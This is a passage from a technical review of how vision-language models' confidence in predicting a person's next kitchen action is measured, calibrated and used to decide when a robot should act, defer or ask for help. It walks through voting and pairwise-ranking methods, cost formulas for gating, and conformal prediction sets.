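Software finds the scores that make the observed wins most likely and converts them into confidences that add up to 1 over all the actions in the five lists. In the example, "close fridge" beats "remove food" three times out of five, and both always beat "take bottle". The best fit therefore lowers the score of "take bottle" without limit, which brings its confidence toward 0 and leaves "close fridge" with 0.60 and "remove food" with 0.40.

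| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | close fridge, 0.60 | remove food, 0.60 | take bottle, 1.00 |
| Weighted vote | remove food, 0.52 | remove food, 0.82 | take bottle, 1.00 |
| Pairwise ranking | close fridge, 0.60 | remove food, 0.40 | take bottle, 0.00 |

"Take bottle" has a confidence of 1.00 under both kinds of voting because all five runs ranked it third. These confidences measure agreement about an action's position in the list, so an action that every run ranks as unlikely can have the highest confidence. The weighted vote also lists "remove food" twice and omits "close fridge". A programmer could filter out the duplicates, but the published formulas allow them.

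Votes for the same action also split when it is worded in different ways, unless software first maps those wordings to one label. Du and colleagues do not describe such a step.

### Measures for a whole list

A robot that keeps several candidates open needs to know how likely it is that one of them is right. Du and colleagues therefore extend calibration error from the first guess to the list. They define the confidence of a list of K guesses as the average of the individual confidences:

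c̄ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

A list is correct if it contains the person's actual next action anywhere. Recall at K is the share of all lists that are correct. The set-level ECE uses the same formula as the ordinary ECE, but replaces the confidence of a single answer with c̄ and accuracy with the share of correct lists.

Normalised entropy describes how evenly the confidence is spread over the list. The evaluator divides each confidence by their sum to get p₁ to p_K, and computes

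H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

The entropy is 0 if one guess has all the confidence and 1 if the confidence is split equally among all the guesses. In the invented case, the entropy is 0.61 for pairwise ranking and 0.97 for majority voting.

### Low accuracy and high confidence

| Dataset and method | Top-1 accuracy | Recall at 10 | Top-1 ECE | Set-level ECE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
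| EGTEA, pairwise ranking | 0.151 | 0.487 | 0.698 | 0.387 | 0.184 |
| EGTEA, majority vote | 0.162 | 0.401 | 0.601 | 0.027 | 0.958 |
| EGTEA, weighted vote | 0.162 | 0.403 | 0.618 | 0.101 | 0.964 |
| EGTEA, single run | 0.160 | 0.425 | 0.240 | 0.322 | 0.749 |
| EPIC, pairwise ranking | 0.026 | 0.124 | 0.638 | 0.027 | 0.419 |
| EPIC, majority vote | 0.030 | 0.114 | 0.598 | 0.232 | 0.958 |
| EPIC, weighted vote | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.626 | 0.273 | 0.972 |
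| EPIC, single run | 0.026 | 0.122 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.891 |

The model's first guess was right in about 15 to 16% of the EGTEA clips and 3% of the EPIC clips, whichever method produced it. Part of the difference between the datasets comes from the number of possible answers. According to *TAP-JEPA* (2026), a paper on a system built for this task, EPIC-KITCHENS-100 has 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes. These give 29,100 possible pairs, though most, such as "pour fridge", never occur.

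Merging helped the rest of the list more. Pairwise ranking had the best recall because it can choose its ten actions from all five lists. Both kinds of voting did worse than a single run. Duplicates would explain this, since each repeated action takes the place of a different one.

The model's confidence was far higher than its accuracy, so it was poorly calibrated as well as inaccurate. If it was overconfident in every group, which is likely with errors this large, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On EGTEA, that gives about 0.85 for pairwise ranking, 0.76 for the majority vote and 0.40 for the single run. For the majority vote, this means that about three-quarters of the runs agreed on the first guess in an average clip, but that guess was right in only one clip in six. On EPIC, average agreement was about 0.63, but the guesses were right only 3% of the time. Wang and Nalisnick's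 VLMs also gave consistent answers about ambiguous galaxies when they lacked the knowledge to answer.

The single run had the lowest top-1 ECE on both datasets, but mainly because its confidences were lower. It was still overconfident by a factor of about 2.5 on EGTEA and 10 on EPIC.

Du and colleagues see a trade-off in pairwise ranking. It concentrates confidence on the first guess, which makes its top-1 calibration the worst of the four methods. But as they raised the confidence threshold, its selective accuracy stayed higher than that of the other methods and its execution coverage fell more steeply. They regard this as desirable where safety matters, because a robot that clearly abstains may be better than one that acts on an ambiguous prediction. A method can be poorly calibrated and still separate correct from incorrect predictions well, since these are independent properties, but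 the size of the effect here is uncertain. The researchers show it as curves, without an AUROC or margins of error, and the starting accuracy is so low that even a large relative gain could leave most executed actions wrong.

The voting methods' normalised entropy values of 0.96 to 0.97 don't show that the model considered several actions plausible. Du and colleagues interpret low entropy as a clear intent and high entropy as several plausible ones, and they describe the voting methods as preserving ambiguity. But if all five runs return exactly the same ten guesses, majority voting gives every rank a confidence of 1, so all ten shares are equal and the normalised entropy is 1, the highest possible value. The entropy is also 1 if the runs disagree completely, because every rank then has a confidence of 0.2. A robot that asked for clarification whenever this entropy was high would ask almost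 every time.

### What the set-level error measures

The set-level figures have a more serious problem. Pairwise ranking produces confidences that add up to 1 over all the actions in the lists, so the confidence of a list, which is the average of the ten highest, cannot exceed 0.1. It would be 0.1 even if the model were certain that the right action was among its ten guesses.

Every clip then falls into the lowest of the ten confidence groups, so the set-level ECE is the gap between recall and the average confidence of about 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from the recall in the results table gives a value close to the reported ECE.

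| Dataset and method | Recall at 10 | Recall minus 0.1 | Reported set-level ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA, pairwise ranking | 0.487 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| EPIC, pairwise ranking | 0.124 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| EGTEA, single run | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.322 |
| EPIC, single run | 0.122 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The formula does not require the single run's confidences to add up to 1, but the match suggests that the ten numbers Gemini stated usually had a sum close to 1.

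For half of the entries, the set-level error is recall minus a constant. Pairwise ranking appears very well calibrated on EPIC (0.027) and poorly calibrated on EGTEA (0.387) because its lists contained the right action about 12% of the time on EPIC and 49% on EGTEA. A model whose lists always contained the right action would have an error of 0.9, and one whose lists contained it 10% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated.

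The same arithmetic explains a pattern that Du and colleagues read as an advantage of pairwise ranking. They varied the number of guesses in the list, K, and found that the method's set-level error fell quickly as K grew, with a minimum at three to four guesses on EGTEA and a steady improvement on EPIC. The average confidence of K guesses can't exceed 1/K, so it has to fall as K grows, while recall rises. The error is smallest where the two meet. On EGTEA, a recall of about 0.3 at three or four guesses would put the minimum there. On EPIC, recall reaches only 0.124 with ten guesses, so the gap between confidence and recall keeps narrowing until the list is almost at its longest. These figures do not support Du and colleagues' suggestion that a robot which keeps a moderate number of candidates may get more reliable confidences from pairwise ranking.

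A person's next action can be at most one of the ten on the list, so the probability that the list contains it is the sum of the ten individual probabilities. If confidence were calculated as this sum instead of the average, a pairwise list would have a confidence of about 1 on EGTEA and 0.97 on EPIC, with errors of about 0.51 and 0.85. Pairwise ranking would then be severely overconfident about its lists as well as its first guesses.

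Voting needs a different correction because its confidences don't add up to 1. The majority vote's set-level error of 0.027 on EGTEA, seemingly the best result in the study, means only that average agreement per rank and recall were both about 0.4. On EPIC, average agreement fell slightly, to at most 0.35, while recall fell to 0.114. The method doesn't link agreement to recall, so the close match on EGTEA may well be a coincidence.

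None of this affects accuracy, recall or top-1 ECE. The study is therefore still good evidence that this model was far too confident in its first guesses, and that merging its answers made the overconfidence worse.

### One clip at a threshold of 0.39

For the fridge clip from section 1, where Du and colleagues kept five guesses per list, the methods let different candidates through. The majority vote let all three through, so a robot would have had to ask about three options. The weighted vote let through only the right answer, pairwise ranking let through only a wrong one, and the single run let through none. The researchers conclude that no method is best everywhere and that a designer should choose the method, the number of candidates and the threshold together for each application.

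That advice is sensible, but the comparison applies one threshold to numbers on different scales. Under the majority vote, a threshold of 0.39 accepts an action when only two of five runs give it the same rank, and actions at all five ranks can pass at once. Under pairwise ranking, the confidences sum to 1, so at most two candidates can reach 0.39. The majority vote's longer list of options may therefore come as much from the formula as from the ambiguity of the scene. A fairer test would set a separate threshold for each method, for example so that they all act on the same share of clips, and then compare how often each is right. A single clip also can't show which method makes which mistake more often.

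### How predictable the next action is

Some errors in kitchen video are unavoidable because the person could reasonably do several things next. Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many in *EgoIntent*. They cut 32 first-person videos of cooking, repairs, gardening and other activities into 3,014 short steps, ending each clip just before the step's outcome became visible. They asked fifteen VLMs to describe the person's immediate goal, its role in the larger task and the most likely next action. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for agreement with the annotators' descriptions.

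All fifteen models scored lowest on predicting the next action. The best, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, scored 43.8, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 32.7. Three people who did the same task on 320 of the steps averaged 60.8, compared with 45.5 for Doubao on those steps. They judged that 32.8% of the cases had several reasonable answers and that another 29.1% could not be predicted reliably from the clip. So ambiguity limits both people and models, but people still predict better from the same video.

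Pan and colleagues also asked the participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 4.18 for the immediate goal, 3.86 for its role and 3.39 for the next action, and the share of questions they considered answerable fell in the same order. People were less confident about the kind of question they found harder. The benchmark's main results show that newer VLMs also struggle with the next action, but they include no equivalent measure of confidence, so they don't show whether the models' confidence reflects this difficulty.

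Many predictions that count as wrong are harmless. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 30.4 for matching the person's actual next action, but 72.7 when a different judging model assessed whether the proposed action was feasible. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the model often proposed something the person could have done. An evaluation with a single right answer, like that of Du and colleagues, counts such a guess as an error, which is appropriate for a robot about to push a door but may be too strict for one that is only fetching something useful.

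Models predict a person's next action better when they see more of the video, but most of the improvement comes only once that action has begun. Pan and colleagues compared four end points for the same 508 clips and averaged the next-action scores of four models. The average was 35.6 when clips ended half a second before the usual point, 39.3 at the usual point, 41.3 once the outcome of the current step was visible, and 52.5 once the next action had begun. A robot that waits until then loses most of the time that predicting would have saved.

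The models also made little use of movement. Shuffling the frames significantly hurt the performance of only one of the four, and three did better with the last frame alone than with the whole clip. Adding 15 seconds of earlier video significantly lowered the scores of three, although this may partly be because the number of frames stayed at 16, leaving fewer for the current step. A hand moving towards a fridge door and one moving away from it can look the same in a single frame, and giving a VLM video doesn't ensure that it uses the direction of movement to tell them apart. Du and colleagues did not vary the length of their clips, so their results don't show whether confidence becomes more reliable as evidence accumulates.

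### Recalibrating the confidence

Overconfidence on this kind of data can be reduced with little effort. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) predicted next actions on EGTEA Gaze+ for a planned wearable device that supports people with tremor. It used a small network, not a VLM, trained on the person's gaze, hand positions and the colours in the scene. Given two seconds of data ending half a second before the action, the network chose among 20 common verbs and "other", and was right 40% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the 15 to 16% reported by Du and colleagues, whose model also had to name the object and had no list of 21 options.

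The small network was also badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.40. Gaus and colleagues corrected this in several ways, using recordings of people who did not appear in the test. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a fixed number to make them less extreme, reduced the ECE to 0.07. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, reduced it to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed. In a replay of the recordings, calibration raised the share of correct actions from 62% to 80% for a gate with a threshold of 0.5, but the gate acted less than half as often.

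A robotics team could correct the agreement between five VLM answers in a similar way. It would only need to record how often the first guess is right when two, three, four or five runs agree. Du and colleagues did not try this, so their top-1 errors of 0.6 to 0.7 describe the raw signals and may be largely fixable. However, the model's low accuracy would still be a problem. The average of a calibrated signal equals the model's accuracy, so with an accuracy of 3%, as on EPIC, at most about 8% of the clips could have a calibrated confidence of 0.39 or more, and the robot would almost never act. The correction can also fail in new conditions. Ferdous's correction made confidence worse in darkness, and Gaus and colleagues warn that the smooth movements in EGTEA Gaze+ differ from those of the patients their device is meant for.

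The two papers point to different conclusions about how much a better predictor could achieve. Gaus and colleagues attribute their 40% result mainly to ambiguity in the data, because a second type of network did no better. But both networks received the same compact measurements, which leave out most of what a person would see in the video. In EgoIntent, human participants did better than the models, which suggests there is still room for improvement.

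### Other models and a real robot

Du and colleagues tested only one lightweight model because the study needed very many queries. There seems to be no published replication with a newer model. A larger model would probably be right more often, since *V-JEPA 2* found that accuracy on EPIC-KITCHENS-100 rose consistently with the size of its video models. It is harder to predict whether a larger model's confidence estimates would also be better.

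Tests on other tasks show large differences in confidence between models. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model at finding the right frame of a video. Both had low accuracy, but Gemini was overconfident while Qwen spread its probability over several options. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, that the reliability of confidence depended on the model. Other VLMs may therefore not share Flash-Lite's high confidence.

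Letting a model reason in writing before it answers could make the agreement between runs more informative. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared VLMs with and without such reasoning on general questions about pictures. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset for which both versions existed. For Gemma 3 4B on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.27, which is still a large error. Reasoning mostly worsened the calibration of token probabilities. None of these tests involved predicting human actions. Reasoning also takes time, which a robot may not have if it must decide before the next action starts.

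The best evidence from a physical robot comes from *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen people steered a two-armed mobile robot while GPT-4o tried to infer what they wanted it to do. In one query, GPT-4o listed the possible actions in the scene, such as putting a toy in the basket or in the bag. In several parallel queries, it then chose among them, using recent images with an arrow marking the gripper's path. The robot offered to take over only when enough answers agreed, and the person could accept or refuse by pressing a key.

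On recorded steering data, this agreement check lowered the share of wrong predictions at every observation length Liu and colleagues tested. Accuracy also rose with longer observation, up to about 100 time steps. In one case, the system made no prediction after 40 steps, when the gripper was still between the basket and the bag, but chose correctly after 100. Participants finished 89% of their tasks with the complete system and 76% when they steered without help, though much of the gain may come from the robot carrying out difficult movements by itself.

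So agreement between answers can be useful even though Du and colleagues found it badly calibrated. The task here was easier than theirs in several ways. A steering command is a deliberate signal to the robot, unlike the movements of someone cooking. GPT-4o chose from a short list, and a person confirmed every prediction before the robot acted, so a confident mistake only meant an extra key press. The participants watched the robot through a video link, so nobody's hand was near the gripper.

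*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes a system for handling predictions that change from moment to moment. A small change in camera view or human motion could make the VLM switch to a different intent and suddenly redirect the robot's help. To prevent this, the system first applies temperature scaling to the VLM's confidences, then combines each new prediction with its previous estimate. It accepts a new intent only if the probability is high and stays stable over several updates.

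Such filtering makes the robot steadier, but it can also introduce overconfidence. Suppose the VLM assigns a probability of 0.6 to "close fridge" and 0.4 to "take bottle" for each of five nearly identical frames. A filter that starts from even odds and treats the five predictions as independent evidence multiplies the odds each time and reaches a probability of 0.88 for "close fridge". The repeated frames add almost no new information, so the filter has to discount them.

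All the kitchen results use video from a camera on the head of the person acting, which shows their hands up close and roughly where they are looking. A robot beside the person sees them from the side or front, where an arm or the fridge door may hide the hand, but it can also see their posture and face. Accuracy could be higher or lower from this view, and a correction fitted to head-camera video might no longer work.

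## Deciding whether to act or hold back

A robot beside an open fridge can err by pushing the door while the person is still reaching inside, or by waiting when it should have pushed. Raising the confidence threshold for acting makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely, so the best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is.

### The cost of acting and the cost of deferring

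Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, express this trade-off as an expected cost per decision:

J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ))

Here τ is the threshold, Cov is execution coverage, and Risk is the share of executed actions that are wrong. C_err is the cost of a wrong action, and C_def is the cost of a deferral, in which the robot switches to a fallback such as waiting. Correct actions have no cost, and every deferral has the same cost, whether or not the prediction was correct.

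For a single prediction that is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × C_err on average and deferring costs C_def. The robot should therefore act when

p > 1 − C_def / C_err

If a wrong push is five times as bad as a wait, the confidence threshold for pushing is 0.8. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. This shortcut requires calibrated confidence. Without it, a developer can try many thresholds on recorded data and keep the one with the lowest J. Gaus and colleagues did this for cost ratios from 0.5 to 20. At the low end, the best gate accepted every prediction, and at 20 it deferred often. The developer still has to decide how much worse a trapped hand is than a wait.

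### How accurate a model has to be

A gate also needs a confidence signal that ranks right predictions above wrong ones. Gaus and colleagues investigated how accurate a model must be before its confidence does this reliably. They tested a purpose-built network rather than a VLM. It combined several kinds of sensor data and picked one activity from a fixed list. They used three datasets, EGO4D (first-person recordings), iAssist (motion and gaze data from daily living) and GTEA (a relative of the EGTEA Gaze+ kitchen videos).

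The researchers trained the network three times each on 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70% of the training data to obtain weaker and stronger versions. For each version, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between uncertainty and errors, which is positive when wrong predictions tend to have higher uncertainty and zero when the two are unrelated. They considered the network competent for gating once this correlation was reliably above zero in all three runs and varied little between them.

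| Dataset | Activities | Test samples | Accuracy in the main tests | Accuracy needed for stable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | about 46% | about 33% |
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | about 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | about 96.5% | about 70% |

Below these levels, confidence ranked errors weakly, and the ranking varied between training runs. The levels are approximate because five amounts of training data give only a few points on each curve. They differ by a factor of two between datasets, and Gaus and colleagues do not present them as universal.

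A gate may help little even when a network is above the required level. GTEA's 46% is well above the required 33%, but when the researchers removed half the frames from its clips, the error rate was 56% both without a gate and with one set to accept 80% of undamaged clips.

On EGO4D, acting on only the most confident 10% of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Always acting costs 0.365 × C_err per decision. The gate costs 0.1 × 0.199 × C_err for its wrong actions plus 0.9 × C_def for its deferrals. The gate is cheaper when

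0.345 × C_err > 0.9 × C_def

so a wrong action has to cost more than about 2.6 times as much as a deferral. The robot could also defer every time, which costs C_def. The table shows all three policies with the cost of a deferral set to 1.

| Cost of a wrong action | Always act | Act on the top 10% | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

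If a wrong action is more than about five times as bad as holding back, never acting is best, because one in five of the actions the gate allows is still wrong. The 10% gate beats both always acting and never acting only when this ratio is between 2.6 and 5, and by at most about 5%. A less strict threshold might do better at some ratios. Halving the error rate doesn't by itself make a gate suitable for actions that could injure someone.

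### Choosing the threshold and the score

Gaus and colleagues compared seven uncertainty scores. Four came directly from the network's output probabilities: their entropy, the gap between the two highest, and two scores based on the highest one. Two measured how uncertain or variable the results were when the network ran 30 times with random parts switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The last was the entropy of the combined predictions of three separately trained networks.

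The choice of uncertainty score made hardly any difference. On EGO4D, all seven scores had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.67. When the researchers set each gate to accept the same share of cases, the gates agreed on nearly every decision to act or defer. Replacing entropy with the gap between the top two probabilities changed the accuracy of executed actions by less than half a percentage point, while moving the threshold could change it by 16.6 points.

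A small simulation gave the same result. The robot had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage, and a wrong choice could cause a collision. As the researchers lowered the threshold and the robot acted on more of its predictions, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average total cost from 1.52 to 3.73. Four of the scores had very similar collision rates when the robot acted in about 40% of cases under each.

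In the simulation, the researchers numbered the seven EGO4D activities and assigned each a direction based on its remainder after division by three, so the activity had no meaningful connection to the movement. A wrong activity label could still produce the right direction. The collision rates therefore illustrate how prediction errors can cause accidents, but they don't estimate the risk from any real robot.

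The finding that scores are interchangeable probably doesn't extend to VLMs. Four of the seven scores summarize the same probabilities, so they were unlikely to differ much. Ferdous found on food photographs that a VLM's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. For such a model, a developer has to choose both the score and the threshold carefully.

The rule for combining signals also matters. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that checks for unfamiliar camera images and widely scattered movement proposals. Requiring both signals to exceed their thresholds produced far fewer false alarms than requiring only one, and the detector still predicted 91% of failures. The paper nevertheless suggests requiring only one signal, the more sensitive rule, where failures could endanger people.

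A confidence threshold doesn't help if confidence rises when it should fall. Gaus and colleagues withheld a fifth of the EGO4D activities from training and then tested the network on them. Its highest probability averaged 0.738 on the withheld activities and 0.663 on familiar ones, so a threshold would have let the withheld ones through more readily. The researchers suspect that the network confidently assigned each new activity to the most similar one from its training.

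Their results on damaged recordings look better, but one of the main figures is doubtful. They report that with half the EGO4D frames missing, a gate set to accept 80% of undamaged clips reduced the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%. The gate would have had to defer more than 30% of the damaged clips to achieve this, even if every deferred prediction had been wrong. Such an increase from the 20% deferred on undamaged clips is unlikely, because the network's average uncertainty barely rose, from 0.803 to 0.813.

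### What this means for VLMs

The VLM that Du and colleagues tested on action prediction was right about 15 to 16% of the time on one kitchen dataset and 3% on the other, far below all three accuracy levels that Gaus and colleagues found. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the VLM's confidence may be too unreliable for gating. The smaller network that Gaus and colleagues tested recognised activities it had seen and chose from at most 20 labels, while the VLM had to predict an unseen action and name both a verb and an object. The network's low accuracies came from too little training data, which may affect confidence differently than a hard task does.

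The rank correlation also depends on how common errors are. If only 3% of predictions are right, the correlation can't exceed about 0.30, even when every right prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. A low correlation at that accuracy would therefore be weak evidence that a confidence signal is poor.

The cost formula supports the firmer conclusion that a robot with a low-accuracy predictor needs a gate that picks out a much more accurate subset of actions to execute. At 16% accuracy, always acting costs 0.84 × C_err, so it beats never acting only if a wrong action costs less than about 1.2 deferrals. At 3% accuracy, the limit is about 1.03. If a wrong action costs five deferrals, more than 80% of the executed actions must be right for the robot to do better than never acting.

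A VLM can meet such a target on an easier task. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and state its confidence, in a test where no robot or person depended on the answers. Without a gate, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.71, it answered 63.7% of the questions, and 9.4% of those answers were wrong. By the cost formula, this gate is better than always answering or never answering when a wrong answer is about 2 to 10 times as bad as a deferral.

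The developer of such a gate has few thresholds to choose from, because the model mostly output a handful of confidence values, such as 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 left coverage almost unchanged at 63.0%, but raising it to 0.92 cut coverage to 17.3%.

Ortiz also reduced the number of frames per video from as many as 18 to 6. Median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, which he takes as evidence that the model doesn't detect when it lacks information. However, the model's error rate without a gate rose only to 27.4%, so most questions were apparently still answerable. With the gate at the same threshold, the model answered fewer questions and its error rate stayed at about 9%, so the gate worked better with missing frames than his interpretation suggests.

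A separate test with token probabilities is more worrying for robots that have to decide early. With frames from only the first half of each video, the model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Instead of setting a threshold, a developer could let the VLM decide when to hold back, but current models usually fail to do so when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested VLMs as robot planners on 6,069 instructions with problems such as ambiguity or physical impossibility. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, withheld action on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, did so on 16.5%.

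Telling a model what its mistakes cost may not help either. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, gave six open VLMs recordings of a simulated robot arm that had failed at a task. Each model could choose a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person for the cause. The right repair cost 1 unit, a wrong one added 10, and a question cost 3. The simulated person gave the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the model's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

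acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

Asking therefore carries the lower expected penalty when p is below about 0.59. If the penalty for a question is only 1 unit, this threshold rises to 0.82. At 6 units it falls to 0.24, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. Unlike the formula of Gaus and colleagues, this calculation allows for a fallback that sometimes fails.

None of the models adjusted to the penalty for asking a question. Three asked every time, whatever the penalty, and another asked in only 19 to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. Their stated confidence couldn't have guided the decision to ask. On failed grasps, one model always stated 50 and another always 100. Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should base the decision on measured accuracy and explicit penalties. This is practical because ordinary software can do the calculation, but the developer has to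 measure accuracy separately for each kind of failure. The models had 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond better to penalties.

### Reading social cues in a café

A robot can sometimes hold back and gather more evidence before acting. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, using a robotic rubbish bin on wheels in a university café. For five days, a hidden researcher steered the robot towards people and recorded how they reacted. The VLM later judged from the video whether each person wanted the robot to come over.

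To avoid querying the VLM constantly, simpler software first looked for people who glanced at the robot or whom the robot had approached to within 1.2 metres. This led to 129 queries on 30 test recordings, whereas checking everyone in view every two seconds would have taken 487.

For each query, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced five independent analyses of the person's behaviour. The system measured disagreement as

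u = 1 − (number of analyses that support the most common intent) / 5

If u exceeded a threshold, the robot "probed", continuing to approach cautiously to provoke a clearer reaction. Otherwise, it approached, left or probed depending on the response to a further prompt. With only two possible intents, u could only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. In a second version, the VLM used the video to check contradictions between its analyses, and the robot probed if they remained unresolved.

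An expert who had also helped label the recordings judged the actions chosen for 108 queries triggered by glances. Probing counted as right only if the person's behaviour was ambiguous.

| Version | Right overall | Deferred because of uncertainty | Deferrals judged right | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 80 of 108 (74%) | 22 | 10 | 70 of 86 (81%) |
| Checking contradictions | 79 of 108 (73%) | 11 | 5 | 74 of 97 (76%) |

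More than half the deferrals were needless by this standard, because the person had already given a clear signal. Bu and colleagues did not run the system without deferral, so the benefit of deferring is uncertain. If the first version had been forced to approach or leave in the 22 deferred cases, it could have been right in at most the 12 with a clear signal, for a total of 82 right decisions. If it had misread all 12 signals, the total would have been 70. Its total with deferral was 80, so deferring could have lowered the number of right decisions by up to two or raised it by up to ten.

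Bu and colleagues warn that their measure of disagreement is not a calibrated probability and treat it only as a rule of thumb for deferring. Their evaluation used recordings, so the people in them could not react to the VLM's decisions.

### When holding back is not safe

In the café, the fallback kept the robot moving towards someone who might not want it there. An unwanted approach was at worst a nuisance, because the robot was slow and made no contact, and people who had waved it off could do so again. The same fallback could be hazardous with a heavy mobile arm.

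Gaus and colleagues tested a worse fallback in their simulation by making the robot drive straight ahead when it deferred, instead of waiting safely. Collisions and costs rose substantially, though the paper gives no figures. The gate could still identify doubtful predictions, but deferring no longer prevented accidents.

Their cost formula can account for this if C_def includes the harm a fallback may cause. Suppose a delay costs 1 unit, the fallback causes a collision in 5% of cases, and each collision costs 20 units. A deferral then costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units. With the EGO4D figures, a wrong action would have to cost at least 5.2 units, instead of 2.6, before the 10% gate beat always acting.

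Even stopping can be dangerous. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. It also describes three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a standard for machines' electrical equipment. Category 0 cuts power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power, and category 2 keeps the power on after a controlled stop. A robot that needs power to stay upright can't use category 0 safely.

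For this reason, a humanoid robot needs a stopping movement, and that movement can fail. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to estimate the probability that a humanoid can reach a stable standing posture from its current state without falling or colliding. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the robot stops before it reaches a state from which it can't stop safely. They trained the network in simulation, then used it on a real humanoid.

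*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports that a learned stopping movement succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states in simulation, which leaves about 6,500 failures. When a stop looks unachievable, the system switches to a damped fall, which may still be a hazard to a person standing next to the robot.

Needless stops are a problem even for a robot arm fixed to a table. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured their effect for two VLAs in simulated household tasks. They saved the simulation's state at many points and replayed it from each one to compare what would have happened if the robot had continued, attempted a recovery or started again.

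One of the VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in about 14 of every 100 attempts. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to resetting the scene and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. Failed attempts ran until the time limit, so stopping one at the very start would reduce the total penalty by about 0.23. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded would add about 1.24, including the reset and the new attempt. Catching every failure at the start would therefore save about 3.1 per 100 attempts, but two or three needless stops among the other 86 would cancel that out. The researchers calculate that even a detector that caught every failure would reduce the total penalty only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the VLA and the timing of the alarms.

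Real detectors did worse. One that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress had a false-alarm rate of 7.25% on OpenVLA-OFT. Because it noticed failures late, that rate needed to be no higher than 1.01% for intervening to be worthwhile. In the main tests, no detector was demonstrably better than never intervening. Intervening was better in some evaluations with a deliberately weakened VLA, because there were more failures to prevent.

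The extra loss from intervening fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when the robot responded to the same alarm by pausing, releasing the object if necessary, moving back and trying again, rather than by resetting the scene. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found that this recovery had a reasonable chance of success at some point in 33 of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT attempts, compared with 14 if the robot simply continued. But the same recovery made success less likely with the weakened VLA. *Body and Soul* (2026), a paper on supervising robot controllers with a VLM, likewise identifies recovery after an alarm as the bottleneck.

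These estimates count only time and resets, since the simulations contained no people. Where a wrong movement could injure someone, preventing it would be worth far more than 0.23 of a reset, so a designer could accept many more needless stops, provided that stopping is itself safe.

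## Sets of possible answers and asking for help

A robot that does not act on its own can ask the person what to do, but it needs a list of plausible answers to ask a useful question. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that determines how long this list, called a prediction set, has to be, and several research groups use it to decide when a robot should ask.

### How conformal prediction works

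Suppose a developer has 19 recorded cases in which a VLM gave each option a probability and someone noted the right answer. For each case, the developer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability of the right answer. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely. The developer wants the sets to contain the right answer in 90% of new cases, so the accepted error rate ε is 0.1. With n calibration cases, the rule is to sort the scores from low to high and take number

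k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the developer takes the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25.

At the fridge, the model now gives "close fridge" 0.55, "take bottle" 0.30 and "remove food" 0.15. The first two stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If only one had stayed, the robot would have acted without asking.

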